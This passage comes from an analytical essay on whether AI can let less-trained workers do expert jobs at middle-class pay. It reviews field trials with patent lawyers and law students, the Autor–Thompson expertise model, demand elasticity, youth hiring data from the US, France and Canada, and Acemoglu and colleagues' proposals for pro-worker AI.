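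Google built the tool, conducted the study, paid its direct costs and employed all six of Autor's co-authors, and the participating firms depended on it for work. Lichtenberg reports that MIT's human-subjects committee determined that MIT was not engaged in the research, while Google described the paper as independent research that Autor did as part of a fellowship at the company. According to the registration, the AI group was twice as large as the control group partly to serve Google's "product user acquisition goals." Google's involvement is a reason for caution about the gains in drafting. Blind grading by an outside firm offers some protection against bias, and a company selling AI would not have hoped for the finding about juniors.

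Every participant was already a lawyer, so the trial can't show whether a paralegal with AI could draft patents. It is relevant to Autor's argument mainly as evidence about how much training and experience workers need to use AI well. If qualified lawyers need seven years of practice before AI improves their judgment, few people outside the profession are likely to gain judgment by using it.

Autor could reply that workers would normally keep the tool, and that with it the juniors improved more than the seniors. That reply holds for drafting, but somebody still has to catch the tool's errors. Nordqvist notes that under US patent office guidance from 2024, practitioners who use AI must still check the accuracy of what they submit. A worker who can draft with AI but can't review the result needs a senior lawyer to check it. That might be a good job, but it would be more like a supervised assistant's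 job than the independent decision-making role Autor hopes to spread.

### When practice with AI teaches something

A trial with law students, run by Minnesota Law faculty members Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz (Minnesota Law, *Research Insights*), had a more hopeful result. The students used AI to synthesize legal materials, apply legal rules and revise their analysis. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that those who used AI early in the process did better later in it, even without AI. The students had even less experience than the junior patent lawyers, so inexperience doesn't always prevent people from benefiting after they stop using AI. But because the benefit appeared within the same process, AI may have helped the students understand the materials in front of them without making them better at law in general.

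The Argentine experiment raises a similar doubt. Right after the main task, participants answered questions about the same problem without AI. Among less educated participants, those who had used AI for the task scored 0.171 SD higher than those who had not, though they still scored 0.200 SD lower than more educated AI users. The whole gain came from an open question about what had caused the problem, and having used AI made no difference to the multiple-choice answers. Participants who had just sent the boss an AI-written diagnosis could have done better on the open question by remembering it.

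When people use AI may affect how much they learn, but the evidence conflicts. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of medical novices learning to diagnose cancer at a Chinese teaching hospital, cites research suggesting that AI help impedes learning when it comes before people have tried to understand a task. Yet the law students benefited from using it early, possibly because they used it to understand difficult material and still had to reason with that material themselves. A tool that supplies the answer leaves much less to do. InFlow was built for writing, and software designed to train junior lawyers might have taught them more.

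### How much of the work is the person's

A high score with AI can mean that the person used the tool well or that the tool produced most of the work. In Argentina, 64% of the people who used the assistant pasted its full text into the reply they submitted. Less educated users were 10 percentage points more likely to do this. The users still made some difference. More educated users gave the assistant more specific instructions and more often mixed its text with their own, and differences in how people used it were associated with about half of the variation in their scores. But some of the narrowing of the gap between the groups must have come from both submitting text the assistant wrote.

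Wiles and colleagues guarded against this by choosing problems that ChatGPT could not solve alone. That protection weakens as AI improves, and the models in all three trials are much less capable than those of late 2026. In Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former in-house counsel from Google and Meta said that experienced attorneys in blind tests often judge AI-drafted patents better than human-drafted ones.

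The patent trial compared lawyers with and without the tool but did not test the tool alone, so it can't show how much the junior lawyers added to their improved drafts. If they added a lot, AI was helping them do more expert work, as Autor hopes, but if they added little, their firms could eventually get the same drafts without them.

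## Whether wider access to expert work would create well-paid jobs

If AI lets many more people do part of a doctor's or lawyer's work competently, that work should pay less by Autor's own account of pay, because it would be less scarce. Autor wants this to some extent, since it would make health care cheaper, but he also wants the new jobs to be good ones. Both are possible only if the work still takes some training and people buy a lot more of it at the lower price.

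### Which part of the job the machine takes

Autor studied the effect on pay with his MIT colleague Neil Thompson. In *Expertise* (2025), they argued that automation affects an occupation differently depending on whether machines take over its hardest tasks or its easier ones.

In their model, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and everyone in it must be able to do every task that machines don't do. A worker can do a task only if their expertise at least matches its difficulty, so the hardest task left to people determines who can enter the occupation. When machines take over the hardest tasks, each worker produces more, but people with less expertise can enter, and pay falls relative to other jobs. If machines take over the easier tasks instead, workers spend more time on the hard ones, pay rises, and fewer people qualify.

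Computers took over much of the routine paperwork that accounting clerks and inventory clerks used to do. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and were left with counting, stocking and weighing, which take less training. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of US accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks nearly tripled, from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

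To test whether this pattern was general, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 across 303 US occupations. They scored the expertise in each task by its vocabulary, on the theory that officials use a specialized word such as "conduit" only when plain words would take too long. They then used a language model's numerical representations of meaning to identify the tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained.

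A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise predicted about 18% higher pay and 40% lower employment. Few occupations changed nearly that much. The same estimates imply about 2% higher pay and 5% lower employment for a rise one-tenth as large. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations with 10% more tasks had about 3% higher pay and 15% higher employment.

These relationships are statistically clear, but changes in expertise accounted for only about 4% of the variation in pay growth that the other variables left unexplained. The vocabulary measure also fails for managers, whose official task descriptions are full of vague phrases like "prepare plans." Among managers, higher scores went with slightly lower pay. The data end in 2018, so they describe the effects of earlier technology.

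An AI system that lets less-trained workers diagnose patients would lower the expertise the job requires, much as computers did for inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson (2026) say in *Beyond Job Displacement* that pay tends to fall when this happens, because more people qualify for the job.

Lower pay for the people already in a job is less damaging to Autor's hope than it sounds, because the same pay can be a raise for those who enter it. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) gives the example of taxi driving. Ride-hailing apps removed the need to know a city's streets or own a taxi license. US employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by around 60% between 2000 and 2018, and their average earnings fell relative to those of other workers. Many of the newcomers had presumably been earning less elsewhere.

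Taxi driving didn't become a middle-class career. In the Autor–Thompson model, an occupation's pay falls to that of other jobs anyone can do once machines take over all its expert tasks. AI can create middle-class jobs only if it lowers the barrier to expert work partway and no further.

### What a lower price does

Autor's argument relies on nearly limitless demand for health care, education and computer code, but he accepts that demand for other products is limited. Agriculture's share of US employment fell from about 35% in 1900 to around 1% in 2022, which he says was "not because we're eating less." Farmers became far more productive, but people could eat only so much.

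Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity stays constant at ε and the price falls by 30%, total spending is multiplied by 0.7^(1 − ε). Spending falls when ε is below 1 and rises when it is above 1.

The table uses invented numbers for a clinic that charges $100 a visit. Ten workers handle 1,000 visits each. AI then lets each worker handle 1,500 visits, and the price falls to $70.

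| | Before | After, elasticity 0.5 | After, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits a year | 10,000 | 11,950 | 20,400 |
| Total spending | $1,000,000 | $837,000 (down 16%) | $1,429,000 (up 43%) |
| Workers needed | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| Spending per worker | $100,000 | $105,000 | $105,000 |

In this example, the number of jobs rises by four if demand is elastic and falls by two if it is inelastic. But spending per worker is the same in both cases, because it equals the price of a visit times the number of visits each worker can handle. Elastic demand therefore creates more jobs but doesn't guarantee that they pay well.

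The $105,000 also has to cover more than wages. If the AI company charges $15,000 a year per worker for its software, $90,000 is left, which is less than before. The clinic's owners may keep some of that, and so may established professionals, as when physicians charge nurse practitioners for supervision. How much the workers get depends largely on how hard they are to replace. If AI has cut the necessary training from six years to one, a clinic can probably find people who will accept less.

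The historical evidence also does not show that demand for medicine or law is elastic enough. In their model, Autor and Thompson assume that the elasticity of demand is above 1 in every occupation. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because employers had all the accounting they wanted, not because too few people qualified.

### If AI does the expert work itself

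All of this assumes the work still needs a person. A system good enough to guide a paralegal through a difficult contract may be good enough to draft the contract alone. The client would then have little reason to pay for the paralegal.

Autor replied in 2024 that tools can create expertise as well as destroy it. Navigation apps made London cab drivers' memorized maps worthless, but without radar, GPS and two-way radios, air traffic controllers "could do little more than squint at the sky." He added that the most important innovations open up kinds of work nobody did before. He also thought that robots able to do physically demanding work in unpredictable places were still a long way off, and pointed to technology companies' failure to deliver self-driving cars.

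The car example is out of date, and Autor has in effect said so. Acemoglu and colleagues, including Autor, wrote in February 2026 that driverless ride-hailing services such as Waymo and Zoox were rolling out across US metropolitan areas and might eventually put human drivers out of work. Replacing a fuse box in an old house takes more dexterity than steering a car, so Autor may still be right about much physical work.

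Autor's remark that AI "does not respect rules" and can't be trusted with facts and numbers has held up less well. In November 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

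AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, now also do a good deal of skilled office work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring the training of AI models to 25% for writing the code that serves those models.

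Autor's original case for giving more workers access to expert decisions didn't depend on AI being unreliable, but the 2026 paper's argument does. In it, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI will more often assist people than replace them because it has to be nearly flawless to work alone, but not to advise. That is convincing for heart surgery. For a lot of office work, though, an employer only needs a system whose mistakes cost less to find and fix than a worker's salary, and the amount of such work grows as the systems improve.

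The objection is therefore stronger for law and programming, where the product is text, than for nursing or electrical work, where somebody has to examine the patient or handle the wires. Autor's essay treats all four as candidates for the same kind of change.

New kinds of work are a better reply, because employers do pay for new expertise. The title "data scientist" dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median earnings of $113,000. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, a summary of research by Autor and three co-authors, attributes the higher pay in new work to the scarcity of the expertise it requires.

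However, new work in recent decades hasn't gone to the people Autor most wants to help. Acemoglu and colleagues report that between 1940 and 1980 new work appeared across the range of occupations, including skilled factory and office jobs. After 1980, much of it was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required far more formal education. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but they required little training, so they paid little. Automation now threatens many of these jobs.

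### Fewer first jobs

The best US data on how employment has changed so far come from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at the same set of firms through June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI language models could do or speed up, and compares the most exposed two-fifths with the rest.

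They found no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. There was no comparable gap among older workers.

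Employers reduced young people's employment mostly by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing them, and base pay hardly changed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people use it more to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for occupations' education levels, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence between exposed and unexposed jobs also began before ChatGPT. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the paper, called the diagnosis "flawed" and argued that AI was not the most plausible explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to one common alternative explanation, high interest rates, by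 noting that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

French evidence on hiring is similar. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for France's central bank, the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

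In Canada there is less sign that AI is responsible for the decline in youth hiring. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

None of this tests Autor's proposal directly, because the data don't track people who take on part of another profession's work. A nurse who takes over decisions doctors used to make would still be recorded as a nurse. But if AI were already lowering the barrier to expert jobs on a large scale, young workers should be among the first to enter them, and in the United States they are instead losing ground in the occupations where AI can do the most.

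The loss of entry-level jobs would weaken Autor's argument even if total employment held up, because many workers get their foundational training in those jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more readily replaces knowledge learned from books than knowledge gained through experience. Junior employees have mostly book knowledge and gain experience by working under senior colleagues. In the patent-lawyer experiment, only lawyers with at least seven years of practice showed a lasting gain from using AI. A law firm that hires fewer graduates in 2026 will save money at first but have fewer lawyers with that much experience in 2033.

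An individual firm has little reason to pay for a junior's training, because the junior can take the skill to a competitor. AI might make training cheaper and shorter. In the customer-service study that Autor cited in 2024, new agents with an AI assistant reached the level of experienced ones in three months instead of ten. But they learned on the job, so a firm had to hire them before they had the skill.

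### Steering AI toward workers

Acemoglu and colleagues' paper sets out how governments might push AI in a better direction. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and they illustrate the idea with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics:

- An "Automator" tells an untrained person which screws to turn. Airlines would no longer need to pay for mechanics' expertise, so pay would fall.
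- An "Assistant" helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults. It makes them more capable, but it also lets novices compete with veterans.
- "Liftoff" trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anybody does that work yet, so the newcomers take nothing from existing workers.

The 2026 paper classes technology as unambiguously pro-worker only if it creates new tasks, as Liftoff does. It calls tools that let less expert workers do what others already do "expertise-leveling", and rates their effect on workers as ambiguous. Its real example is the pulse oximeter, which lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen, a task that once required a blood draw, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. Most of what Autor proposed in 2024 is expertise-leveling. He had always expected some experts to lose, but the 2026 paper is much more explicit that letting more people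 do existing expert work doesn't by itself make workers as a group better off.

Acemoglu and colleagues think markets produce too few pro-worker tools, partly because of how profits get divided. Workers who are hard to replace can demand a share of the profits, so managers may choose technology that makes those workers replaceable even when it lowers total output. AI companies have built their businesses around selling automation. Many also aim to build AI that exceeds all human abilities, and a firm that expects to succeed soon has little reason to design tools for workers. In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues doubted that such AI was "anywhere close to imminent." Progress since then makes that doubt harder to share, and some of their proposals would take years to work.

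They list nine directions for US policy. The government would back AI tools for health care and education, which together make up about 24% of the economy. It would also build its own AI expertise, support worthwhile projects through grants and competitions, make the tax code less favorable to automation, as the 2020 task force had wanted, and promote competition between companies. The remaining proposals would give workers more say over technology, protect their expertise as intellectual property and loosen occupational licensing.

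The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro worker AI*, objects to the definition of pro-worker AI. Under that definition, a technology must spread capabilities to more workers and also raise the value of those capabilities, which usually requires scarcity. Gans points out that education levels expertise too. Literacy stopped earning a large premium once schools taught everyone to read, yet nobody calls universal schooling bad for workers. This is a good argument against treating leveling as second best, and it arguably helps Autor's 2024 proposal more than it hurts it, but it doesn't show that newly trained workers would earn middle-class pay.

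Gans also complains that the nine policies have no clear connection to a market failure. Acemoglu and colleagues describe several possible failures, but they concede that there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI investment goes into automation, and they rely on anecdotes. Without such estimates, a government can't tell whether a subsidy is needed or how large it should be.

Another difficulty is that the same software can help workers or control them. Acemoglu and colleagues praise Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that gives custodial workers advice and checks that they have finished each job. They contrast it with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, but guess that the technology differs little. They can't say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses its app, and a grant for building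 the assistant wouldn't stop employers from doing so.
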